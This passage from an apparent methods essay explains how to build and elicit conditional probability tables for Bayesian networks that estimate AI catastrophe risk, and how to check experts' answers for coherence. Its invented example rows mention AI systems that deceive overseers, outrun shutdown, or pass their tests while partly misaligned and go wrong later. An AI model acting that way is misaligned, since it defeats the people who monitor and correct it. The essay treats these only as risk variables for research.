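InterBeta needs only two rows, the best and the worst. The modeller fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to each. Weights for the parents then determine where each remaining row lies between the two. Blomaard and colleagues also tested a variant, ExtraBeta, in which experts choose one fairly good and one fairly bad row that they can picture, and the method extrapolates to more extreme rows. It often did as well as InterBeta, provided the two rows were far enough apart. That could help with AI, where the worst row may describe a world that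 no expert can imagine clearly.

### Grouping first, weights second

Most of these methods rely on some form of independence of causal influences, the assumption that each parent affects the child through its own mechanism. Drury and colleagues (2025) relax this assumption with surjective independence of causal influences, which lets several parents share a mechanism as long as every mechanism has at least one parent. Parents that share a mechanism form a group, and independence has to hold only between groups.

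They describe three versions and recommend starting with the first, which uses logical rules to combine parents into mechanisms and probabilities to get from the mechanisms to the child. The second uses probabilities for the first step and logical rules for the second, and the third uses probabilities for both. They also apply the idea to noisy-OR. With six parents in three groups, this version needs three numbers instead of six, once the experts have settled the rules within the groups.

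Weights are much safer to use after the grouping. In the earlier example with four yes/no parents, two "both" rules produce the mechanisms "overseers are deceived" and "system outruns shutdown". Drury and colleagues illustrate the second stage with Hassall's algorithm, which divides the sum of the active mechanisms' weights by the total weight. The result is 0% when no mechanism is active and 100% when all are, which is too extreme for a catastrophe. If an expert instead sets these endpoints to 2% and 38% and weights the mechanisms equally, each mechanism alone gives 20%. These three numbers reproduce the pattern of 2% and 20%, which grouping by subject could not do.

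Drury and colleagues have yet to compare a full network built this way with an existing one.

### How the methods compare with full tables

Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2016), in *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks*, evaluated five methods, including ranked nodes, the Cain calculator and functional interpolation, on two simple examples of human error. Slides from 2015 show two kinds of interaction they were looking for, in a 36-row table whose parents are task complexity, time pressure and the quality of the controls. In the first, the worst controls make an error very likely regardless of the other factors. In the second, high complexity and high time pressure together make an error very likely.

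Weights alone do a poor job of representing a single dominant factor or an interaction between factors. Even if the controls have 80% of the weight in a weighted mean, good values for the other parents still pull the result towards safety when the controls fail. A weighted maximum can let one factor dominate, but it can't make two factors dominate only when they occur together. Mkrtchyan and colleagues found that the methods they compared were limited in representing interactions among several factors and differing degrees of uncertainty. Functional interpolation had the least trouble, but it needs eight corner rows for this table, and that number doubles with each additional parent.

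Blomaard and colleagues reached a different ranking when they rebuilt tables that experts had filled in completely. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. An average of 0.13 is roughly the gap between 50:50 and 74:26, and 0.35 the gap between 50:50 and 85:15. The results below are for their largest elicited table, which has 72 rows and four child states and comes from a network about polar bears.

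| Method | Numbers asked for | Rows with the right most likely state | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 71% | 0.23 |
| InterBeta with parent weights | 11 | 76% | 0.13 |
| InterBeta with a weight for every row | 78 | 82% | 0.03 |
| Functional interpolation, best version | 32 | 63% | 0.25 |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 57% | 0.35 |
| Ranked nodes fitted to elicited rows | 32 | 54% | 0.28 |

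InterBeta with parent weights needed 11 numbers instead of 288 and got the most likely state right in about three rows out of four. Adding a middle row raised agreement on the most likely state to 81% but also raised the KL divergence to 0.65, so more anchors don't always help. A computer fitted every method's settings to the full table, so these are best cases, and experts who have to choose the weights themselves would probably do worse.

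Perkusich and colleagues compared the weighted sum and ranked nodes at a Brazilian software laboratory, in two networks for choosing product features and screen designs. Collecting the weighted-sum answers took 93 minutes for six tables and 41 minutes for another four. The experts also gave the result they thought most likely in each of 15 test scenarios. The weighted sum matched 13 of these and ranked nodes matched eight. These counts measure agreement with the experts' expectations, not with actual outcomes. The two methods were also administered differently: a facilitator sat with the experts for the weighted sum, whereas they filled in spreadsheets for ranked nodes.

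Both methods placed the options that the teams had chosen near the top, but they often gave very different probabilities. For the typical feature or design, about a third of the probability would have to move to turn one method's distribution into the other's. For one screen design, the weighted sum gave a 70% probability of high value, while ranked nodes gave a 95% probability of medium value. Either method might be good enough for choosing which AI safeguard to fund first, but the estimated probability of a catastrophe could depend heavily on which one the modeller used.

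### Choosing a method

The choice depends on how the parents combine. The table counts the answers needed for a three-state child with five three-state parents.

| Method | Answers | Patterns it can reproduce | Patterns it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 486 | Any | None |
| Weighted sum | 10–34 | Opposing parents, where either may win | A combination worse than every anchor row |
| Ranked nodes | 7 | A trade-off, a weakest link, or one parent being enough | Two-peaked rows, or different patterns in different parts of the table |
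| Cain calculator | 24 | Missing conditions that each remove a fixed share of the effect | Parents that change each other's effect |
| Likelihood method | 17 | Effects that cancel out or compound | An effect that reverses direction |
| Functional interpolation | 64 | Any interaction between extreme states | Anything special about the middle states |

A cheap check is to ask the expert directly about the row that looks most dangerous and compare the answer with the calculated one.

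For some quite natural tables, every method in the list fails except eliciting the full table. Suppose developers use an AI system for some of their own safety work. The child is a serious accident within a year, and the parents are how well aligned the system is and how much of the safety work it does. The numbers are invented.

| Alignment | Little of the work | Half | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2% | 3% | 4% |
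| Partial | 3% | 8% | 20% |
| Good | 2% | 1.5% | 1% |

A poorly aligned system fails its tests, and the developers soon withdraw it. A partly aligned one passes them and goes wrong later, so the middle row has the highest risk. A well-aligned system finds faults that people miss, so giving it more work lowers the risk instead of raising it.

For the worst case, partial alignment with most of the work, each method goes wrong in its own way:

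- Weighted sum: if better-aligned systems usually get more of the work, the anchors are 2%, 8% and 1%. With equal weights, the formula gives 4.5%.
- Functional interpolation: the corners are 2%, 4%, 2% and 1%, and the point midway between poor and good alignment is 2.5%.
- Cain calculator: it needs a best state for each parent. If the modeller picks good alignment and little of the work, the result is also 2.5%.
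- Ranked nodes: the result for partial alignment has to lie between those for poor and good alignment, so it can't exceed 4%.
- Likelihood method: giving the system most of the work instead of a little has to change the odds of an accident by the same factor at every level of alignment. In the table, this halves the odds with good alignment and multiplies them by eight with partial alignment.

Grouping doesn't shorten this table either, because two parents that interact this strongly belong in the same group, and that group's table is the original one. The modeller has to ask all nine questions, which takes an hour and a half at ten minutes a row. If the accident node has other parents, the modeller can keep these two in a separate group and use weights for the rest.

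## How the questions are put to experts

Even a shortened table has to be filled in by asking experts questions. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, divides this work into five stages: choosing and motivating the experts, training them, preparing the questions, holding the interviews and checking the answers. In the three-node example, the four-row table gives the probability of catastrophe depending on whether a developer has deployed a misaligned system and whether monitoring fails. Before anyone gives a number for that table, the experts have to agree on what "catastrophe", "misaligned" and "monitoring fails" mean.

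### Agreeing on definitions

One expert may take "monitoring fails" to mean that a single alert goes unread, and another that nobody notices anything for years. Their answers to the same row could differ tenfold even if they hold the same views about AI. Renooij recommends choosing experts who helped draw the network, because they already know its definitions, and keeping the written definitions at hand during the interview. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, want questions whose answers someone could in principle check. Here, that means setting an end date, a minimum death toll for "catastrophe" and a minimum length for the monitoring failure.

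Precise wording is not enough when specialists disagree about the concept itself. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, whose members diagrammed the main arguments about AI risk, had this problem with terms such as "mesa-optimizer". The word roughly means a trained system that pursues its own goal, which may differ from the one its developers trained it for. Researchers who define it differently are answering different questions when they estimate how likely mesa-optimizers are. The team also expected that people who were not already concerned about the idea could not answer usefully, so most answers would come from those who were.

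The team therefore planned to use card sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology, to study the experts' vocabulary before asking for any probabilities. An interviewer gives the expert cards with terms from AI safety and asks them to group the cards in a way that seems useful. The expert talks through their reasons and doubts, adds cards for missing terms, and copies any card that belongs in more than one group. The interviewer asks why certain cards are together and whether other people would agree. The team meant to compare the results across experts to see where their ideas of the problem conflict.

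When the team described card sorting, they had tested it only among themselves and had found no way to present the results except in long discussions of each session. They do not seem to have published any sessions with outside experts since, so it is unknown whether the method leads to better probabilities. It could still show a modeller that a question needs to be split in two.

### Choosing and training the experts

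The project's members thought the right experts depend on the question. AI safety researchers can help with disputed definitions, but machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists may know more about a particular event. People who explain a problem well may not be good at prediction, and generalist forecasters may be better at it. In their method for cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues had experienced forecasters question specialists about their reasons.

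Hanea and colleagues cite research that found no correlation between how well people judge uncertain facts and their credentials or recommendations from peers. They advise recruiting people who differ in knowledge, experience, age and gender. Renooij puts the best group size at around three, and Hanea and colleagues consider five to twelve sufficient, though both cite the same 1999 paper. With fewer than five people, one unusual answer can distort the average, and beyond twelve, each extra person adds little.

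Training usually consists of practice questions whose answers the interviewer knows, followed by feedback. Renooij recommends including some questions from the network's own field and warns against letting mistakes discourage the experts. Experts who think their numbers have to be "correct" are less willing to cooperate, so the interviewer should explain that the aim is to record their own judgement. Van der Gaag and colleagues told their oncologists that rough answers would do, because a sensitivity analysis would later show which ones needed more care.

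Hanea and colleagues know of no formal study, apart from some on undergraduates, showing that training and feedback work. The oncologists may have been fast partly because of practice, since van der Gaag and colleagues thought that the earlier, failed methods had made the task less daunting for them. AI experts who are new to estimating probabilities would probably be slower at first.

### The order of the rows

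It makes sense to start with the best and worst rows of the table. Barons, Mascaro and Hanea (2021), in *Balancing the Elicitation Burden and the Richness of Expert Input*, suggest a sequence for a table about households' food security. The interviewer asks how likely each level of security is when every factor is at its best, and then when every factor is at its worst. Next, the expert names the most important factor and rates the importance of each of the others relative to it, for example 80% as important. The InterBeta formula fills in the remaining rows.

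Barons and colleagues tested the formula on complete tables from five experts. With weights for the parents, the rebuilt tables had KL divergences of 0.05 to 0.13 from the originals. The researchers took the best and worst rows from the completed tables, so they did not test whether experts answer differently when they start with those rows. Starting with them also assumes that the expert knows which rows are extreme. In the example where developers use AI for their own safety work, the most dangerous row was in the middle of the table. Barons and colleagues advise asking experts beforehand whether any combination of factors has a special effect.

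Van der Gaag and colleagues grouped the questions in each row of the table, which all concerned the same situation, so that the oncologists did not have to keep switching between imaginary patients. They advised the oncologists to start with the easiest probability and then divide the rest of the 100% among the others. Barons and colleagues asked for all 48 entries in the food table, including those that could have been calculated from the others, and rescaled the answers for each situation to add up to 100%.

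The oncologists also found a quicker way of moving between rows. After describing one kind of tumour, they said that patients with another kind were "10% worse off". Van der Gaag and colleagues call this a trend. With the oncologists' agreement, they took it to mean that 10% of the patients at each stage would have been one stage further on. The same method could work for harm from AI (the numbers are invented):

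| Harm | Monitoring works | "10% worse off" if monitoring fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 63% |
| Moderate | 20% | 25% |
| Severe | 8% | 9.2% |
| Catastrophic | 2% | 2.8% |

An expert can fill a whole row of the table with one remark, but, as Renooij points out, its meaning must be recorded carefully. In this example, the probability of catastrophe rises by 40%, not 10%. An expert who meant a rise of ten percentage points would have given 12%.

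### Wording a conditional question

A question in mathematical notation, such as P(C | M, F), is precise but confuses people who are unsure what belongs on each side of the bar. With frequency wording, the expert instead estimates how many cases in a group fit the outcome. In Renooij's example, the expert imagines 100 patients with a certain kind of tumour and says how many could swallow only liquids.

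The evidence for frequency wording comes partly from Tversky and Kahneman's puzzle about Linda, a bright woman who had been active against discrimination as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit each description, most people gave a smaller number for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers. Frequencies also help people notice when their answers add up to more than 100.

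Asking experts for frequencies works best when the cases are real. Barons and colleagues did this for food security, where the experts could think of real households. For a catastrophe, experts would have to imagine 100 worlds in which a developer has deployed a misaligned system. No expert has seen such a world, and they would have to decide for themselves how the 100 worlds differ.

The oncologists had similar trouble picturing a hundred patients, so van der Gaag and colleagues asked "how likely" an outcome was for a single patient. A question for the worst row of the catastrophe table could follow the same pattern:

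"Suppose that a leading developer has deployed a misaligned AI system, and that monitoring has missed harmful actions by AI systems for at least 30 days. How likely is it that an AI system causes more than ten million deaths before the end of 2036?"

Renooij also recommends asking for the probability that the event does not happen, which helps to counter overestimation. If the two answers add up to 130%, the expert can reconsider both.

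Murray and colleagues condition their questions on an AI model's capability level. For example, they ask how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to a model could develop a certain kind of malware, if a given coding task is the hardest the model can solve. A task counts as the hardest if the model solves it and easier ones more than 90% of the time and usually fails at harder ones. The experts also have to infer from the task what else the model could do. Their inferences may differ, so their written reasons matter as much as their numbers.

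### The answer scale

Many experts dislike writing down probabilities because a number suggests more accuracy than they can offer. Renooij and Witteman, in *Talking probabilities*, proposed a vertical scale with numbers on one side and words on the other. The expert marks a point on the scale.

The words came from four studies, which van der Gaag and colleagues summarise. People listed the expressions they commonly use, and the researchers kept the seven most frequent. Other people put these in order, and a third group compared them in pairs to show how far apart they were. This gave each expression a position:

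| Expression (translated from Dutch) | Position |
|---|---|
| Certain | 100% |
| Probable | 85% |
| Expected | 75% |
| Fifty-fifty | 50% |
| Uncertain | 25% |
| Improbable | 15% |
| Impossible | 0% |

In the fourth study, people made the same decisions whether the information came in words or in numbers. The oncologists liked the scale and relied more on the words when they felt less certain. But they took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, because they prefer it to "impossible" when they talk to patients. Without the printed numbers, their reading of the word would have caused a misunderstanding.

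The scale has little room for small probabilities. The oncologists never wanted to give any, but three of the four rows in the catastrophe example have probabilities of 3%, 1% and 0.25%. On a line 15 centimetres long, these would all lie within half a centimetre of "impossible". Renooij notes that a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the probability by the same factor, would solve this, but that people naturally think in equal steps. Experts could also give odds, so that 0.25% becomes about 1 in 400.

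Betting questions elicit a probability without asking the expert for a number. The interviewer offers a choice between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a known probability, then changes that probability until the expert has no preference. The oncologists found it hard to think about winning a prize if a patient died. A bet on a catastrophe is worse, because the expert may not survive to collect the prize. With a probability wheel, the expert compares the event with a spinner landing on a coloured sector, but very small sectors are hard to tell apart. Both methods are also too slow for large tables.

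### Finding one's way through a large table

Software can make it easier to move through hundreds of rows. Wang and Druzdzel built a view that shows the table as a tree, with branches the expert can close when not in use. The expert can put the parents in the order that feels most natural and fill several rows with the same probabilities at once. To set the probabilities, the expert drags the bars of a graph or the edges of a pie chart, and can lock any value that should stay fixed.

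In their experiment, people using the bar graph were 41% faster and 11% more accurate than people typing numbers, and 35% faster and 3% more accurate than people using the pie chart. Experts still have to type very small probabilities, because a mouse isn't precise enough to distinguish one in a hundred thousand from one in a million.

The software gives each state of a new yes/no node a default probability of 50%. Wang and Druzdzel acknowledge that it does not clearly show which numbers came from an expert and which are defaults.

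Tables that a formula has already filled in carry a similar risk. Barons and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Hassall and others, in which experts could edit such tables but made few changes. Some were short of time, and others had no strong view. Murray and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They sent a security specialist twelve probabilities with reasons, having falsified three of them, and the specialist objected to all three. But this was one person, and an expert who catches a planted falsehood may still accept a formula's number that is only moderately wrong.

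### Checking and revising

Renooij passes on advice to end each session after an hour, and Hanea and colleagues cite a guideline of about 20 questions a day. At 20 questions a day, the 50 estimates in the ransomware exercise would take two and a half days, and a table of 256 rows would take almost thirteen. Hanea and colleagues say that nobody seems to have measured how the quality of the answers falls as the number of questions grows.

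Asking every question twice to see whether the expert gives the same answer is rarely possible. Renooij suggests showing the expert several finished rows side by side and asking whether the differences between them look right. In the example, an expert who sees 20% for a misaligned system with failed monitoring and 3% with working monitoring can consider whether monitoring really matters that much. The interviewer can also enter an observation into the network and ask whether the new probabilities seem reasonable. (Whether the answers obey the laws of probability is a separate check.)

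### Combining a group's answers

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares procedures for groups of experts in health care. Four of these procedures illustrate the main choices.

| Procedure | Contact between experts | Answers | Final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries only | Several private rounds | Agreement, or an average after a fixed number of rounds |
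| IDEA | Discussion after the first answers | Two private rounds | Average, with or without weights |
| Sheffield framework | Discussion led by a facilitator | Private, then as a group | Agreement |
| Cooke's method | None needed | One private round | Average weighted by results on test questions |

In the Delphi method, experts see how their answers compare with the group's and may revise their own. Users of the method disagree about when to stop, and their definitions of consensus range from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version stops after a fixed number of rounds and averages the answers, so it doesn't need a definition of consensus.

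IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For a quantity, experts give the same four numbers as in the ransomware exercise, which are the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. For the probability of an event, the standard format leaves out the confidence. Experts give the limits first so that they consider reasons in both directions before settling on a best guess.

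The limits are harder to interpret for a one-off event. A range of 10% to 30% for the success rate of a common cyberattack makes sense because someone could count the successes, but no count could show whether the same range was right for a single catastrophe. Hanea and colleagues still advise asking for limits, because they suspect that this improves the best guess, but they would use only the best guess in the calculation. On that advice, Pilditch should have left the standard deviations in his model out of his simulation.

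In the Sheffield framework, the facilitator asks experts what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion. This lets them agree on a group answer without giving up their own views. Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can still make the final range too narrow, and that the method needs an experienced facilitator.

Suppose three experts give 5%, 20% and 60% for the worst row of the catastrophe table. Their average is 28%. In the discussion, the group learns that the third expert assumed the monitoring would never recover. Once this misunderstanding is cleared up, the third expert lowers their answer to 25%, and the average falls to 17%. Under Delphi, the third expert might see only that their answer was unusually high. Under Cooke's method, nobody would correct the misunderstanding, though the interviewer might notice it in the written reasons.

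Soares and colleagues find little or no evidence for choosing between the procedures, and Hanea and colleagues know of no sufficiently large experiment that compares them. Data from IDEA sessions suggest that experts stay close to their first answers unless they hear good reasons to change them, and that discussion usually improves the group's judgement. In one study with three experts, the group's answer under the Sheffield framework was better than any of the experts' initial answers.

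Soares and colleagues suggest consensus methods where evidence is scarce, because experts can learn from each other, but warn against them where the full range of views matters. Both conditions apply to AI catastrophe, so IDEA seems a reasonable compromise, since experts discuss the question without having to agree.

### Weighting by test questions

In Cooke's method, experts also answer questions to which the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three values, which the truth should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, about nine in ten true values should lie between the lowest and highest. The method gives experts more weight for coming close to that rate and for giving narrow ranges, so an expert whose ranges contain only four in ten true values has almost no influence on the result.

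Hanea and colleagues cite an analysis of 63 professional studies with 322 experts, in which performance-weighted averages were mostly more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones. Barons and colleagues, however, used equal weights for their pollinator table because the experts' measured performance didn't justify unequal ones. Soares and colleagues add that performance weighting may give a lot of weight to experts who are well informed but biased.

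The method depends on test questions that resemble the real ones. Hanea and colleagues say the two should have the same format and require the same kind of thinking. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which experts forecast antibiotic resistance and answered test questions about the same resistance rates in earlier years. AI catastrophe has no past record from which to draw such questions. The nearest substitutes would be questions about benchmark scores, AI incidents or cyberattacks, but Hanea and colleagues say nobody yet knows how well experts' skill transfers to related subjects. Someone who forecasts next year's benchmark scores well might still be poor at judging whether a misaligned system could defeat its overseers.

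Small probabilities also make the scores uninformative. Suppose one expert gives 1% to each of 20 unrelated events and another gives 5%. The chance that none of the events happens is 82% by the first expert's numbers and 36% by the second's, so seeing none happen only slightly favours the first expert. Cooke's method avoids part of this problem by scoring experts on quantities, because each one shows how far off the expert was. But the method is rarely used for probabilities of events, which are what a catastrophe table contains.

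### Rows that an expert will not accept

Sometimes an expert cannot answer because of the condition in the question. Renooij says that if a condition is incomplete or unnecessary, the interviewer should record this and the modeller should change the network. Experts also raise other objections to questions from AI risk models, and the interviewer should record each kind differently.

| The expert's objection | What to record | What the modeller can do |
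|---|---|---|
| "Those two things can't both be true." | That the combination is impossible, and why | Merge the parents or add an arrow between them |
| "That will never happen." | The expert's probability for the condition, and an answer that supposes it has happened | Keep the row |
| "That term doesn't mean anything." | The refusal and the reason for it | Define the term again, or replace the node |
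| "It depends on something else." | The missing factor, with an answer for each of its states | Add a parent, or calculate an average |
| "That makes no difference." | That the rows are equal | Ask once, or remove the arrow |

If two parent states can't occur together, the network's structure has to give their combination a probability of zero. Entering a zero for the risk of catastrophe in that row of the table isn't enough. Suppose developers race without restraint with probability 40% and governments strictly enforce a treaty with probability 20%, but never both. The risk of catastrophe is 5% in a race, 0.5% under a treaty and 2% otherwise, which gives 2.9% in total. A network with no arrow between the two parents assigns a probability of 8% to the impossible combination. A zero in that row lowers the total to 2.6%. If the expert skips the row and the software's default of 50% stays in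 place, the total is 6.6%.

An expert who thinks a condition is very unlikely but possible still has to fill in the row of the table that assumes it. Suppose one expert gives a 50% probability that a developer deploys a misaligned system and a 20% probability of catastrophe if that happens. A sceptic gives 0.2% for the deployment and enters 0% for catastrophe given deployment because "it won't happen", which counts the same doubt twice. Averaging each entry separately gives 25.1% × 10%, or about 2.5%, whereas the average of the two experts' own totals is 5%. If the sceptic supposes that the deployment has happened and also answers 20%, both calculations give about 5%.

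The interviewer could ask, "Suppose you learn that you were wrong and a developer has deployed such a system. How likely is a catastrophe then?" The sceptic may reply that developers in that world must be more careless than expected, and so give a higher probability. That inference is a legitimate part of the conditional probability, but the interviewer should record it because it may reveal a parent variable missing from the model.

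In an example from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks team, an expert asked for the rate of progress in computer hardware replies that it depends on whether AI has already sped up economic growth. The team planned to use such replies to change the model's structure as well as its numbers. If adding another parent variable is impractical, the expert can give an answer for each case and say how likely each case is, and the modeller can calculate the weighted average.

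If an expert refuses to estimate a row because they reject a concept in it, no number can represent that refusal. Entering 50% would invent an opinion, and leaving the expert out would make the table reflect only the views of experts who accept the concept. The modeller can offer a definition that avoids the disputed word, such as "a system that hides its actions from its developers" in place of "a misaligned system". If the expert still objects, the table should note how many people declined the row and why.

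## When an expert's probabilities contradict each other

A set of probabilities is coherent if it breaks no law of probability. A network's tables are coherent as long as every entry is between 0% and 100% and each row adds up to 100%, so modelling software accepts tables that contradict what the expert believes. The contradiction appears only when someone asks the expert a redundant question, meaning one whose answer the tables already imply.

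Suppose an expert judges whether a leading AI developer will cut its safety testing in the next five years (A) and whether one of its systems will cause a serious accident (B). The expert gives 30% for A, 60% for B if A happens, and 10% for B if it doesn't (the numbers are invented). Multiplying these out gives the probability of each combination of A and B.

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
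| Testing cut | 18% | 12% |
| Testing not cut | 7% | 63% |

The four cells add up to 100%, as they would whatever the expert's three answers were. The probability of an accident is 18% + 7% = 25%. If the interviewer then asks how likely an accident is overall and the expert says 40%, the four answers are incoherent. Without that fourth question, the modeller would have published 25% as the expert's probability of an accident when the expert believes it is 40%.

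The expert cannot tell from the contradiction alone which answer is wrong. The expert could reach 40% by raising the probability of A to 60%, or by raising the probability of an accident without cuts to 31%. Changing only the probability of an accident after cuts is not enough, because even raising it to 100% gives 37% overall.

### Questions that expose a contradiction

The quickest check is to ask the expert for the overall probability and compare it with the weighted average of all the rows. This takes one question whether the table has four rows or 256. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, and errors in rare rows barely change it. The overall probability must also lie between the lowest and highest rows. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe killing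 more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median answer was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who gives those two answers can't coherently say 15% overall, unless they think some intermediate speed is more dangerous than both.

An interviewer can also reverse the condition by asking, "Suppose a serious accident has happened. How likely is it that the developer had cut its testing?" The expert's tables imply 18/25, or 72%. If the expert is right about the 40% chance of an accident, the 30% chance of cuts and the 60% chance of an accident after cuts, the answer should be 18/40, or 45%. A reply near 72% suggests that the 40% was careless. A reply near 45% suggests that the expert thinks an accident without cuts is more likely than the 10% in the table.

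Another check uses the rule that most people broke in the Linda puzzle, that an event cannot be more probable than a broader event that includes it. A catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe by 2100, so the probability for 2100 must be at least as high. The institute's median expert forecasts for rapid progress pass this check, at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The forecast of 15% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 also passes, because it is above the 10% for AI alone.

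Modellers often expect a table to be monotone, meaning that adding a danger never lowers the risk. No law of probability requires this, so a violation is only a reason to ask the expert whether they meant it. In a table with eight yes/no parents, 1,024 pairs of rows differ in a single parent, and a computer can list the pairs in which adding a danger lowers the risk. *Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks with Domain Experts* (van der Gaag, Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen, 2008) addresses how to check the property with experts. Checking a whole network is much harder. In *Provisional propagation for verifying monotonicity of Bayesian networks*, Rietbergen, van der Gaag and Bodlaender (2014) warn that violations can occur despite careful engineering. They show that the general problem takes a prohibitive amount of computing, though their algorithm reduces it substantially.

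### Returning to the expert or finding the nearest coherent set

The best way to resolve the contradiction is usually to show the expert the calculated 25% next to the 40% and ask which of the four answers they would change, because only the expert knows whether they had another cause of accidents in mind. The interviewer should show all four answers together, since an expert who sees only the 25% may adopt it to save effort.

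If the expert is no longer available, the modeller can look for the coherent set of numbers closest to the answers. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, describe the standard method, the coherence approximation principle. It minimises the distance

√[(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²]

where the p's are the expert's answers and the y's are the repaired ones, which must obey the laws of probability. In the example, the repaired overall probability must equal the one that the other three repaired numbers imply.

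| Question | Expert's answer | Repaired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing cut | 30% | 34.0% |
| Accident, if testing is cut | 60% | 62.8% |
| Accident, if testing is not cut | 10% | 15.5% |
| Accident overall | 40% | 31.6% |

The repair spreads the correction over all four answers, and the distance between the two sets is 0.11.

Collins and colleagues report that, for simple laws that involve only sums, the nearest coherent set of probabilities is unique and always more accurate than the original answers. For example, if an expert gives an event 70% and its opposite 50%, the nearest coherent pair is 60% and 40%. This reduces the sum of the squared errors slightly either way, from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't.

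The laws for conditional probabilities involve products, so this guarantee does not cover them. Collins and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to repair such answers this way. They treated conditional and unconditional answers separately to keep the calculation manageable.

Squared distance also works badly for small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance that a misaligned AI system is deployed, a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. These imply a 0.6% chance of catastrophe overall, but the expert says 3%. The table compares the usual repair with one that measures distance in ratios, so that doubling a probability counts the same whatever its size.

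| Question | Expert's answer | Nearest in percentage points | Nearest in ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned system deployed | 5% | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| Catastrophe, if deployed | 10% | 10.1% | 17.6% |
| Catastrophe, if not deployed | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophe overall | 3% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The two repairs give the same total risk but different breakdowns of its sources. In the first, about 70% of the risk comes from worlds without a misaligned system, because raising the probability in that row by one point moves the total the most. In the second, only 6% does. A modeller who used the first repair to choose safeguards might spend money on the wrong problem, so it seems safer to use ratios for catastrophe tables, or at least to try both repairs.

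### Giving incoherent experts less weight

When several experts answer, the modeller can give less weight to those whose probabilities are further from coherent. One common formula sets each expert's weight to e^(−β × distance), where distance is the expert's distance from coherence and the modeller chooses β. With β = 10, the expert in the testing example gets about a third of the weight of a fully coherent expert, and with β = 100 almost none.

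Weighting experts by how coherent their probabilities are requires no test questions with known answers, so it can be used where Cooke's method has none. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* explains that a plain average is not enough because it requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question, and real experts often do neither. Collins and colleagues credit that 2008 work, by Predd and others, with improving group forecasts about sports and the economy. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied weights to nearly half a million estimates by about 16,000 people concerning the 2008 US presidential election, and reports that the weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than forecasts made coherent without weights.

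Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) extended the method in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. In their data, 58 psychology students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, whether he was not, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether one or the other was. Collins and colleagues reanalysed the answers by drawing 1,000 random groups of each size up to 100. Coherence weighting reduced the average error by at most 21.4% compared with equal weights, with the strongest weighting and the largest groups. Most of the gain from adding people came with the first ten.

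Weighting people by their coherence worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the Moon will give coherent answers without remembering the earlier ones, while someone who is guessing probably won't. When the statements are side by side, even a guesser can make the numbers add up. But people who are confidently wrong are coherent too, and so is anyone who gives 50% to both a statement and its opposite. Weighting people by their coherence on the other topics helped little, and it gave almost no gain when the related statements were together.

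Collins and colleagues also reanalysed experiments in which 2,858 people estimated how likely a turtle was to belong to one of two species, given data about its genes. Weighting by coherence improved accuracy again, but the strongest weights became less accurate in large groups. In this task, anyone who applied the laws of probability correctly to the data got the right answer. With AI catastrophe, no expert knows the answer as people know who first walked on the moon, and there are no data from which to calculate it. Coherence may still be a sign of careful thought, but the gains measured in these tasks don't apply to AI catastrophe.

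Weighting experts by the percentage-point gap between their stated and implied probabilities would also favour sceptics. Suppose one expert says 30% but their tables imply 6%, while another says 0.3% but their tables imply 0.06%. Both are out by a factor of five, but the first expert's gap is 100 times larger in percentage points, so the first expert would lose far more weight.

### The conditional trees study

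*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study of AI extinction risk, checked each forecaster's answers for coherence as they gave them. The researchers wanted to find the events in the coming decades that would tell people the most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, with AI as a proximate cause. A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network in which each event changes the probability of that outcome.

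The researchers first interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate forecasting) for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would raise that probability a lot. By default, an interview traced one path through events at three successive dates. A writing team turned the ideas into 75 questions that someone could later settle as true or false.

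Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and their answers helped choose 13 questions for a longer survey. The superforecasters answered all 13 and were told to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts each answered three or six, which the researchers picked at random. The forecasters had already given an overall probability of extinction. For each question, they gave the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if the event happened.

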